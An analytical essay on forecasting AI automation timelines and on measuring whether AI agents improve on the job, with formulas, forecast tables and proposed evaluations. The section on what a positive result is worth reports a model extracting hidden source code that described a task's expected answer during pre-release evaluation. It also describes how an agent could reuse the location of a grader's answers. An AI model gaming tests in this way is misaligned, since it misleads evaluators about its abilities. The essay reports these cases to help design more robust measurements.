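A forecaster's simplest option is to extrapolate the existing trend and ignore the gap in on-the-job learning. AI companies are betting on something similar, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. They train models on millions of tasks with checkable answers, and optimists expect the resulting problem-solving skill to make up for weaknesses such as not learning from experience.

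Ignoring the gap has worked well for time horizons. Cotra extended the trend to forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, and the best horizon had passed that by November. Lowering the forecast to account for a missing ability would have made it worse. But METR's tasks require little local knowledge, so this doesn't show that the same approach would work for jobs that depend on such knowledge.

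A forecaster can instead add a delay. If the missing ability shortens a model's time horizon by some factor, then

delay = doubling time × log₂(factor)

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts time horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies at a third to a half of those on METR's tasks. If horizons double every four months, models reach any given level on the companies' tasks four to six months later. That delay reflects every difference between the two sets of tasks, not just the need for local knowledge. The factor of 5 to 18 from METR's comparison of outside contractors with its own maintainers suggests a longer delay of 9 to 17 months, though the factor probably shrinks on longer jobs.

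A fixed delay is too short if the gap keeps growing, as it would if each advance depended more on experience than the last. In that case it makes more sense to slow the trend, for example by assuming some measure doubles every eight months instead of every five. Redwood Research sees no sign that the gap on internal tasks is growing quickly.

The strictest approach is to treat on-the-job improvement as a separate milestone that automation requires in addition to general ability. Patel's June 2025 forecasts did this by placing human-like learning four years after week-long projects. Requiring both can greatly lower the forecast probability of automation by a given date. If two independent advances each have a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, the chance that both arrive by then is 25%.

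The fifth treatment gives memory a fixed share of a general-intelligence score. *A Definition of AGI*, which Hendrycks, Song and colleagues published in October 2025, divides human-level intelligence into ten abilities worth 10% each. Two of them are long-term memory storage and accurate retrieval from memory. GPT-5 scored a little under 60% overall and zero on long-term memory storage.

A system that could store nothing new could still score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize this problem and compare such a system to a person with amnesia. Adding up the points treats abilities as substitutes, so better hearing can make up for having no memory. Using the lowest of the ten scores would treat every ability as essential, and the same system would get 0%. Neither number measures how much office work the system could do, so the score is more useful for describing a system's strengths and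 weaknesses than for predicting its effects.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes one of the most detailed forecasts of AI progress. Its AI Futures Model estimates when a company will have an Automated Coder, meaning the company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The model tracks effective compute, the computation used to train an AI system, adjusted for better algorithms. It simulates how quickly this grows, accounting for AI's help with AI research, and calculates when it reaches the level required for an Automated Coder. Nobody knows that level, so *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates it in three ways, called anchors.

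The original anchor is METR's time horizon. The forecaster chooses the horizon an Automated Coder would need and extrapolates the trend to that point. Lifland and colleagues see two weaknesses in this method: it is unclear which finite horizon, if any, would be long enough, and people disagree about how much the trend will speed up.

The coding speedup is how much faster engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. The forecaster estimates today's speedup and its growth, and the model uses these to calculate when AI could do all the coding. Lifland and colleagues give this anchor the most weight because they are more confident about the speedup that full automation would bring than about the time horizon it would require.

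For the revenue anchor, Lifland and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The leading AI developer's annualized revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which currently rises by about 15 points a year. The forecaster guesses how much the developer would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. Lifland and colleagues expect revenue growth to slow, and use a current rate of fivefold to sevenfold a year.

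Each forecaster weights the three anchors and then adjusts the result by judgment. The table shows their August forecasts for an Automated Coder, which assume development goes as fast as technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
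| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's median had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), so it moved about two years earlier within eight months.

All three anchors gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. But he chose the inputs for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent measurements. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs.

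### Kokotajlo's estimate in three numbers

A simpler version of the speedup anchor needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes coding at AI companies twice as fast, that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speedup of 20 times, and that the speedup minus one doubles every five months. Subtracting one leaves only the part that AI adds, since a speedup of 1 means no help at all. The time remaining is

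doubling time × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. With a doubling time of eight months, it takes 34 months, until June 2029.

The evidence for these inputs varies widely. A METR study found speedups of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff reported an average speedup of 4. The average in an earlier survey was 1.25, and the rise from 1.25 to 4 implies a doubling time of only two months. But the earlier survey covered heavy users of Claude Code, and the two surveys used different kinds of average. After correcting for an unusually strong new model, Lifland and colleagues get about three and a half months. Kokotajlo uses five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who expect slower growth.

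The table changes one input at a time, with the others at Kokotajlo's values.

| Change | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Speedup now is 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Speedup now is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Automated Coder needs a speedup of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 8 months | 34 | June 2029 |

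Uncertainty about today's speedup therefore moves the date by about as much as a substantial slowdown of the trend. The speedup at full automation matters much less. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median from the AI Futures Project's full model, adds only four months.

### Where on-the-job improvement enters

The August update doesn't mention on-the-job improvement, either in its description of the model or among the forecasters' adjustments. Lifland moves his forecast later to allow for unknown limitations of the model and a possible shortage of training data. Halstead lowers the model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, partly because of unknown problems. Kokotajlo makes almost no adjustment. A forecaster worried about on-the-job improvement could count it among the unknowns, but the update doesn't show that any of these forecasters did.

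The model could reflect the missing ability only indirectly, through the setting for how difficulty is distributed across coding tasks. Under one choice of distribution, AI automates most tasks early but takes much longer to automate the last few, which could include tasks that depend on months of experience. The model assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, so this setting can delay full automation but not prevent it.

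In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo still expects automated AI research to come first, probably in 2027, and thinks limitations such as learning inefficiently from data will then "melt away relatively quickly". In his forecast, on-the-job improvement is therefore a result of automated research rather than a prerequisite for it.

### The November update

In November, METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before changed these forecasts sharply. The central estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

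Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

The new update is about a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company with such a system would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The table shows when it would arrive according to different methods.

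| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each capability point | July or December 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the speedup of 1.7 | February 2027 |

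None of these methods has a separate term for on-the-job improvement. All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Other forecasters are more cautious. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast, gives a 10% to 20% chance that a feedback loop in AI research will produce an enormous acceleration within three years. His median date for full automation is 2040.

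In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) questions how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI. Anthropic may also have given its researchers more compute for experiments, and doubling the growth of that compute could by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli also distrusts staff-reported speedups, which reached 12x in October. By his calculation, a true speedup of 7x would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40% of headcount, which Tadepalli converts to a speedup of about 1.3x. The question compared current models with GPT-5.2, so the full speedup would be larger, but the answer is still far from 7x.

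His main objection matters more for on-the-job improvement. METR measured progress in AI research, and its results don't show whether an excellent AI researcher could quickly produce a system that does every other kind of work. People who expect slow progress usually think this step depends on data from outside AI research, which takes time to collect, and METR's report gives them little reason to change their minds.

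Patel has changed his mind about AI research but not about the value of learning on the job. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he maintains that poor learning limits what models can do at work, and that GPT-6 still "can't be my video editor". But because computers can check many results in AI research, he thinks models could automate it without being able to learn well on the job, and that the automated research could then develop this ability. Two of the best-known forecasters in this debate now largely agree on the order of events.

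### Counting the same weakness twice

The speedup engineers get from today's agents already reflects how little those agents learn on the job. If an engineer has to explain the code to an agent again every morning, that time reduces the measured speedup. A forecaster who extrapolates the speedup and then adds a year to the timeline because agents don't learn is counting the same weakness twice. The same applies to revenue, because customers decide what to pay for agents with their current faults.

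The tasks METR chose for its time-horizon trend capture little of how much worse AI systems perform because they don't learn on the job. A forecaster can reasonably discount the trend for this, unless they have already accounted for it by requiring a very long time horizon for full automation.

A weakness already reflected in a trend can still slow it later. Halstead makes this point about "epistemics and alignment", roughly whether AI reasons soundly and does what people intend. Any problems with these qualities have already held down the speedup. Those problems will hold it down more in the future if technical skill is of little use without these qualities and the qualities improve more slowly than technical skill does. The same reasoning applies to on-the-job improvement.

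A standard formula from computing shows how this could happen. Let h be the share of the original working time that AI can't shorten, and s the speedup on the rest. Then

overall speedup = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

Suppose, for illustration, that a programmer spends 20% of their time on work that requires accumulated experience, and that AI speeds up only the rest. If AI does the rest 2.7 times as fast, the programmer's overall speed doubles. To triple it, AI has to do the rest 6 times as fast, and to quadruple it, 16 times. However fast AI does the rest, the overall speedup stays below 5 times.

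Kokotajlo's speedup of 20 requires h to be below 5%. Agents without on-the-job improvement could therefore reach it only if notes, documentation or new model releases covered almost everything that engineers learn from experience. A speedup of 2 is poor evidence of whether they do, because it is well below the limit whether h is zero or 20%.

If the missing ability starts to slow the trend only later, it delays full coding automation by less. Suppose the doubling time stays at five months until the speedup reaches 4, then rises to eight months. Full coding automation would then take about 29 months from August 2026, compared with 21 without the slowdown and 34 if the slowdown had started immediately.

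### A formula for uncertainty about whether it matters

The treatments so far require a forecaster to decide how much on-the-job improvement matters. Someone who is unsure can average over the possibilities:

P(impact by t) = (1 − n) × P(C by t) + n × P(C and L both by t)

C means that AI's other abilities are good enough for the outcome being forecast, L means that its on-the-job improvement is good enough, and n is the probability that the outcome requires L. If the outcome requires L, both C and L must hold; otherwise, the forecast depends only on C.

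Suppose n is 0.5, the probability of C by the chosen date is 0.6, and the probability of L by then, given C, is 0.5. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. The chance of having both is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so

P(impact) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45

The formula gives 0.6 if we ignore the missing ability (n = 0) and 0.3 if we treat it as a strict requirement (n = 1).

The same formula can be written as

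P(impact by t) = P(C by t) × [1 − n × (1 − P(L by t, given C by t))]

This form shows that a disagreement about n matters more when L is less likely. If L is 90% likely once C has arrived, even a forecaster who is sure that the outcome requires L should lower the probability of the outcome only from 0.6 to 0.54. If L is only 20% likely, the same forecaster should lower it to 0.12. Much of the disagreement between Patel and Kokotajlo in 2025 was about how likely L is once C has arrived, rather than about n.

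The chance that office automation as a whole requires on-the-job improvement, n, is easily confused with the share of office work that requires it. If n is 50%, the example gives a 45% chance of automation and a 55% chance of none. If instead half of all office work certainly requires on-the-job improvement, there is a 30% chance that AI can do all the work, a 30% chance that it can do half, and a 40% chance that it can do none. The average share of work AI can do is still 45%, but the chance that it can do at least half is 60%. A government planning for unemployment would want to know which of the two a forecaster meant.

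### Different values for different outcomes

The value of n should depend on what is being forecast, because the case for needing on-the-job improvement is weaker for coding than for much other office work. The table changes only n and keeps the other inputs at 0.6 and 0.5. All values are again illustrative.

| Outcome | Chance that it requires on-the-job improvement (n) | Probability of the outcome |
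|---|---|---|
| Automating coding | 0.1 | 0.57 |
| Automating AI research | 0.2 | 0.54 |
| Automating most office work | 0.7 | 0.39 |

In a real forecast, P(C) would also differ between the rows, since most office work requires a wider range of abilities than coding. The table isolates the effect of n, which is small for coding and AI research. Even doubling n for AI research to 0.4 would lower its probability only to 0.48.

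The weight also depends on how the outcome is worded. Mowshowitz argued against Patel in 2025 that models could transform the economy without ever learning on the job, because companies would reorganize work around what the models could do. A forecast of "a large economic effect" should therefore give on-the-job improvement less weight than a forecast that AI will replace most office workers in their present jobs, which requires AI to fit into existing ways of working.

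### When the two advances come together

Multiplying the separate probabilities of C and L would be correct only if they were independent, and they probably aren't. More computing power and better research methods would help with both. If Kokotajlo is right, automated AI research would also make on-the-job improvement much more likely to follow soon.

Suppose C has a 60% chance of arriving by the chosen date, L has a 40% chance, and n is again 0.5.

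| How the two are related | Chance of having both | Probability of impact |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Somewhat likely to arrive together | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| L never arrives without C | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The middle row is the original example. The relationship between L and C matters more as n rises. For an outcome that certainly requires on-the-job improvement, the probability would be 0.24 if L and C were independent and 0.40 if L never arrived without C.

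Progress on C could also make L less likely by a given date. If companies succeed by training models on ever more tasks in advance, they may see less reason to spend money on systems that learn during use. There is too little evidence to estimate the size of this effect, but a forecaster who assumes a strong positive relationship between C and L should explain why the effect doesn't apply.

### Why a late arrival could be sudden

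A lower probability of automation in the next few years doesn't imply that it will be gradual when it comes. While AI can't improve on the job, its other abilities keep getting better, and this one weakness prevents the automation of a growing amount of work.

Suppose three quarters of all office tasks require on-the-job improvement, and that AI's other abilities are good enough for 20% of tasks in 2027 and 80% in 2031, whether or not the tasks require such improvement. AI that can't improve on the job could then do 5% of tasks in 2027 and 20% in 2031. Gaining that ability would raise the share from 5% to 20% in 2027, or from 20% to 80% in 2031. The later jump is four times as large, and could be larger still if copies of a model pooled what they learned.

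The ability may arrive gradually, however. Patel expects the first versions to be limited and to improve over several years. Companies would also need time to give agents access to their records, check the work and reorganize jobs around them. A forecaster therefore has to estimate two dates, when AI could do the work and when companies will use it. If missing on-the-job improvement pushes the first date back by four years, companies may have time to deploy weaker agents, and the gap between the two dates could be shorter than if AI had been able to do the work in 2027.

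## Which measurements would give early warning

Forecasters who give any weight to on-the-job improvement need a way to tell when AI systems have become capable of it, preferably long before employment figures change. Most existing tests compare memory systems with one another, and a test that does this well may still give poor early warning.

A good leading indicator changes early enough for people to act on it. It rarely misses a real change or gives a false alarm, and it is hard to raise without improving the underlying ability. These properties often conflict. Employment figures are hard to fake but come far too late, while laboratory papers come early but may not predict later progress.

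### What a positive result is worth

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a new agent can learn a job roughly as well as a person. An evaluator has a test that comes out positive for 80% of agents with this ability and for 20% of agents without it. Among 100 such agents, 30 would have the ability, and 24 of those would test positive. So would 14 of the other 70. After a positive result, the probability that the agent has the ability is

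(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%

A negative result would lower it to about 10%.

Reducing false alarms makes a positive result much more informative than reducing misses does. If the test detected 95% of real cases instead of 80%, a positive result would raise the probability to 67%. If it still detected 80% of real cases but gave false alarms in only 5% of the others, a positive result would raise the probability to 87%.

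A positive result on a second test of the original quality would also raise the forecaster's estimate from 63% to 87%, provided the two tests' errors were independent. If the developer had trained the agent on similar task streams, both tests might give false positives because of that training. Even if the tests' errors are independent, an agent without the ability has a 79% chance of passing at least one of seven tests of this quality, so a forecaster who reacts to any single positive result will often be wrong.

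Agents can game a test without help from their developers. METR (2026) detected more cheating in its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol than for any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR warned that its time-horizon estimate depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts. Cheating could distort a test of on-the-job improvement even more. An agent that discovers on task 5 where the grader keeps its answers can write this down and use it on every later task, while a reset agent has to rediscover it each time. The first agent would show a large gain without having learned anything about the job.

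Even a sound measurement can stop working as models improve. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), many developers in its productivity trials had begun running several AI agents at once, so the time they spent on each task had become a poor measure of productivity. The tasks METR used to estimate time horizons were also nearly too easy for the best models, and in May it added a notice that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with that set. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A warning test for on-the-job improvement therefore needs to work for agents that learn several times better than today's.

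### Seven proposed measurements

Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure on-the-job improvement. Asawa said he would bet that any three recent papers on continual learning used almost completely different evaluation methods. The thresholds in the table are proposals, not established standards.

| Measurement | Proposed sign of arrival |
|---|---|
| Gain on private task streams | At least half of what newly hired people gain on the same tasks |
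| Gain over a long stream | Higher over the last 100 of 500 tasks than over the middle 100 |
| Retention after drift | At least 80% of the earlier gain, immediately on unchanged facts and within 10 tasks on changed ones |
| Transfer to unfamiliar kinds of task | At least a third of the gain on familiar kinds |
| Time horizon after experience | At least four times that of a reset copy |
| Cost per accepted result | Half the starting cost after six months with the same model, and clearly below the cost with a new copy |
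| Learning from another copy | At least half of the gain from the agent's own experience |

Continual Learning Bench already shows how to measure gain. For early warning, the streams should come from real work and stay private so that developers can't train on them. Evaluators should run the reset agent as often as the experienced one, and give the same tasks to people new to the work for comparison. The most likely false alarm is an agent that was trained on similar streams. Adding a completely new kind of stream each year would help expose this.

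An agent's gain over 40 tasks doesn't show whether it would still be improving after a year. Asawa wants to extend the benchmark to hundreds or thousands of tasks. One failure in the sales stream shows how an agent can get stuck. The agent forecast too high, lowered its forecast, learned that the new one was too low, and went back to the original figure instead of trying a number in between.

A stream of 500 tasks, run five times with experience and five times with resets, requires 5,000 attempts. The tasks in Continual Learning Bench cost about ten cents each with Sonnet 4.6, so the total would be about $500. Longer histories and more realistic tasks could multiply that many times, but an AI company could still afford it. The main risk of a false alarm is that later tasks may be harder for a model without experience, which leaves more room for experience to help. Shuffling the task order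 between runs deals with this. The test can also miss a real improvement if the stream runs out of things to learn. A small database has only so many quirks, so even an ideal learner's gain on it would level off.

To test retention, the evaluator changes some of the facts partway through without telling the agent, whereas Continual Learning Bench announces its database migration. Questions about the changed facts show how soon the agent notices, and questions about the unchanged facts show whether it kept what was still true. If the evaluator asked only about changed facts, an agent that threw away all its notes and quickly relearned everything would pass.

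Long-serving employees are useful partly because their experience transfers to new tasks. Someone who has spent six months on a company's invoices will usually handle its contracts better than someone hired that morning. To measure transfer, the evaluator would give an experienced agent and a reset copy the same tasks, of several kinds that the experienced agent has never done at that workplace, and compare their results. One new kind isn't enough, because agents' abilities vary so much between tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference (running models after training).

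General habits could cause a false alarm here. An agent that has learned in any workplace to submit something before the deadline will do better at almost any task. In the half-hour research tasks, notes from an unrelated stream helped two agents as much as relevant notes did. The comparison should therefore include an agent with equally long experience in an unrelated workplace.

### A time horizon for experienced agents

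METR's time horizon describes an agent that is new to the work. An evaluator could measure an experienced agent's horizon in four steps:

1. Choose a private codebase with a long history and have the agent fix 200 past problems in their original order.
2. Save a copy of everything the agent has stored.
3. Start every test run from that copy, using later problems of different lengths from the same codebase, and give the same problems to a reset agent that has only the project's documentation.
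4. Time outside programmers on the test problems and fit a success curve for each agent, as METR does.

Restarting from the saved copy prevents the agent from applying what it learns on one test problem to the next. If each practice problem took 20 minutes, all 200 would take less than three days. That would fit into a pre-release evaluation, since METR's ordinary time-horizon tests already take at least one to two weeks.

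Forecasters can convert the ratio of the two horizons into months of progress. If horizons double every four months, an agent whose horizon doubles with experience has gained the equivalent of four months of model releases. The proposed ratio of four corresponds to eight months. A ratio close to one would mean either that the agent had learned little or that there was little to learn from the codebase. Forecasters could tell which by timing the regular maintainers on the same problems, because the maintainers' experience would help them if there was something to learn.

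Estimates of long horizons are very imprecise because, as Cotra explains, METR's set has few very long tasks and METR often had to guess how long people would need for them. If each horizon were uncertain by a factor of three, a ratio of four could be noise. But both agents attempt the same problems, so a wrong guess about a problem's length affects both curves and partly cancels out. The evaluator can also compare the agents' success rates problem by problem without using human times.

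The test would give a false alarm if some later problems nearly repeated earlier ones, since the agent could copy its old fix. Evaluators would have to remove such problems, although some repetition is normal in real jobs.

Evaluators could also measure how much an agent's experience on the job helps the people who use it. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to spend eight hours making a model-training script run faster with either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8. An evaluator could instead give everyone the same model, but randomly assign half of them a copy that had already worked on the codebase. This would also measure benefits that a time horizon doesn't, such as users having less to explain to the agent. The pilot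 used only one task, and a proper trial would need many.

Measuring time horizons for experienced agents could also help explain why AI does better on benchmarks than at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based time horizons with those that OpenAI and Google report for work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, whereas Redwood Research's estimate implied a factor of only two to three. This difference may be partly because Naam extrapolates the benchmark horizons from a general capability index. If unfamiliarity with the workplace causes much of the gap between benchmarks and work, experienced agents should have far longer horizons on internal work than reset ones, but experience will help less if the cause is vague instructions and messy tasks.

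### Measurements from real deployments

An employer cares most about what it pays for each piece of work it can use. Passing an automatic test isn't enough for that. According to METR's *Notes*, the maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The measurement should therefore count only accepted results:

cost per accepted result = (computing cost + cost of staff time) / number of accepted results

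Staff time includes writing instructions, checking the work and correcting it. The table gives an invented example for 100 attempts.

| Agent | Accepted results | Total cost | Cost per accepted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New agent, first month | 50 | $1,100 | $22.00 |
| New copy, sixth month | 65 | $900 | $13.85 |
| Experienced agent, sixth month | 80 | $700 | $8.75 |

The cost falls by $13.25 in six months, but only $5.10 of that comes from the agent's experience. A new copy would also save the other $8.15, perhaps because the staff have learned to write better instructions or have stopped giving the agent work it can't do. Without the new copy for comparison, the company would attribute the full $13.25 to the agent's experience.

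People seem to get better at using AI. In its March report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that users who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users. The difference was about 3 points among people doing the same narrow kind of task, and about 4 after Anthropic also controlled for model, type of use and country.

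Anthropic points out that early users may have been more skilled from the start, and that people who got poor results may have left. Claude also judged which conversations succeeded. The comparison can't separate what users learned from anything the product retained about them. A vendor with similar figures could easily present them as proof that its agent improves with use.

Measuring whether copies learn from one another requires two related sets of tasks. One copy works through the first set, and the evaluator gives its stored experience to a new copy that starts on the second. Suppose a reset agent scores 0.40 on the second set, a copy with borrowed experience scores 0.52, and a copy with its own experience of tasks like those in the second set scores 0.60. Borrowed experience then raises the score by 60% as much as the agent's own experience does. This would be a false alarm if the useful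 part of the borrowed experience was public knowledge, such as how a common accounting program works, so the reset agent should have the program's manual.

Copies of a model can also share experience through training. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and have an independent auditor verify the figures. In the paper's example, a company spends 19% of its computing power on serving customers and trains on 2% of that customer work. A sharp rise in the share of customer work used for training could mean that a company had found a good way to learn from deployment, or that it was collecting ordinary training data for its next model.

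### The order in which signals would appear

Laboratory papers would probably be the first sign if the advance involves changes to the weights. Most published experiments used small models, and success there doesn't guarantee success in a large commercial model. Scaling up can take years even for a simple idea. Patel notes in his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that the training method behind reasoning models looks simple in hindsight, yet OpenAI needed two years to get from GPT-4 to o1.

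If an advance in on-the-job improvement comes from better use of notes and context, there may be no paper about it. Asawa believes changes to the weights will matter most in the long run, but expects one or two years of easy progress without them. A company could make much of that progress by updating its harness, and outsiders might notice only that the product worked better.

Pre-release tests and internal use come next, in either order. Staff at an AI company would be among the first to notice that they no longer had to give an agent the same correction twice. The company could count repeated corrections in its records. METR has already tried to estimate productivity from similar records, using 5,305 Claude Code sessions from its own technical staff.

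Customer logs are more convincing because they cover many kinds of work, but they take longer. Observing improvement over six months takes six months, and few customers keep the same model that long. Opus 4.6, for example, came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Unless a customer keeps some agents on the old model, it will be hard to separate the effects of experience from those of new releases.

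Revenue changes later and also depends on many other things. A more specific sign would be customers staying with a vendor when a rival releases a better model, because switching would mean starting again with an agent that knows nothing about the company. Long contracts could produce the same pattern, so forecasters would need to look at customers who are free to switch. Employment figures change last, after companies have reorganized the work and decided not to replace employees who leave.

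### Would a flawed version come first?

Patel expects plenty of warning because AI companies have an incentive to release new methods quickly. He predicts they will release a "broken early version" of continual learning before a system that learns like a person, which would give customers time to see what the early version could do and where it failed. Another reason to expect an early release is that a system that learns on the job needs real work to learn from, and customers have far more of it than an AI company does.

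However, the companies have stronger models that they haven't released. In Anthropic's August risk report, an unreleased "Model 2" scored 62.8% on a test of whether models could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggests that Model 2 might be specialized for internal work, or that Anthropic might consider it too dangerous to release or too helpful to competitors. The company could hold back a model that learned well on the job for the same reasons, and try it out on its own code and research.

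Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with steady progress apart from a single jump when Mythos appeared. The acceleration becomes clear only when the internal models are included, so outsiders can miss it.

Patel could therefore be right that a flawed version will come first but wrong about how much warning the public gets. Suppose it would normally take 18 months to turn the flawed version into a good one. If AI research is going twice as fast, it takes nine months. If the company also keeps the flawed version to itself for the first six months, the public has three months of warning instead of 18. These numbers are illustrative, and competition could shorten the secret period. Even so, internal signals probably deserve more weight than Patel's argument implies.

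### What outsiders can see

AI companies have begun to publish more about their internal use of AI, but little of it directly shows whether agents improve on the job. Anthropic reports how much of its research AI performs, how well it oversees its agents and how it allocates computing power. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers agent use and its cost relative to staff, how researchers spend their time, code changes, experiments and a capability index. Most of these figures would rise if agents improved on the job, but they would also rise if the company had a better model.

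OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had achieved its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't require the system to improve on the job.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies help pace AI development using pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would commit not to go beyond certain levels until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's own loss figures and noted that loss doesn't depend on the later stage of reinforcement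 learning. It also doesn't depend on anything an agent learns at work. A company could keep its models' loss constant while its agents became much better at learning on the job, and a limit based on loss alone wouldn't reflect that change.

Outside evaluators can see more, but not everything. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks and included interviews with about 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, but METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that METR's team was equivalent to two and a half full-time staff and that Anthropic could decline its requests. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, and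 a working method for on-the-job improvement would be that kind of information.

A company's public reports can also differ from its internal view. In its public August report, Anthropic estimated that its research had accelerated by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and included the possibility that the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

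Reports also arrive late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by July 15, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low at the time. METR published the review on November 5, almost four months later, which is about how long time horizons take to double at the recent pace.

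In the spring, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a small staff survey and counting a missing answer as a negative one, and recommended that the company report evidence that would serve as a better leading indicator. The ratio between the time horizons of experienced and reset agents would suit this purpose. An evaluator could measure it on a company's own codebase and publish it without revealing how the agent learns. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its internal risk teams have, which should be enough to measure the ratio.

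The same measurement could settle a forecast. Patel's bet for 2032 is about whether AI learns any white-collar job "as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human", and two reasonable judges could disagree about whether it had. A more precise question would be whether, by the end of 2028, an agent with 200 tasks of experience in a codebase will have at least four times the time horizon of a reset copy. The question would also have to name an evaluator and be void if nobody ran the test. METR warns that its published results aren't a complete record of the most capable models, so the lack of a positive result might mean only that nobody had run the test.
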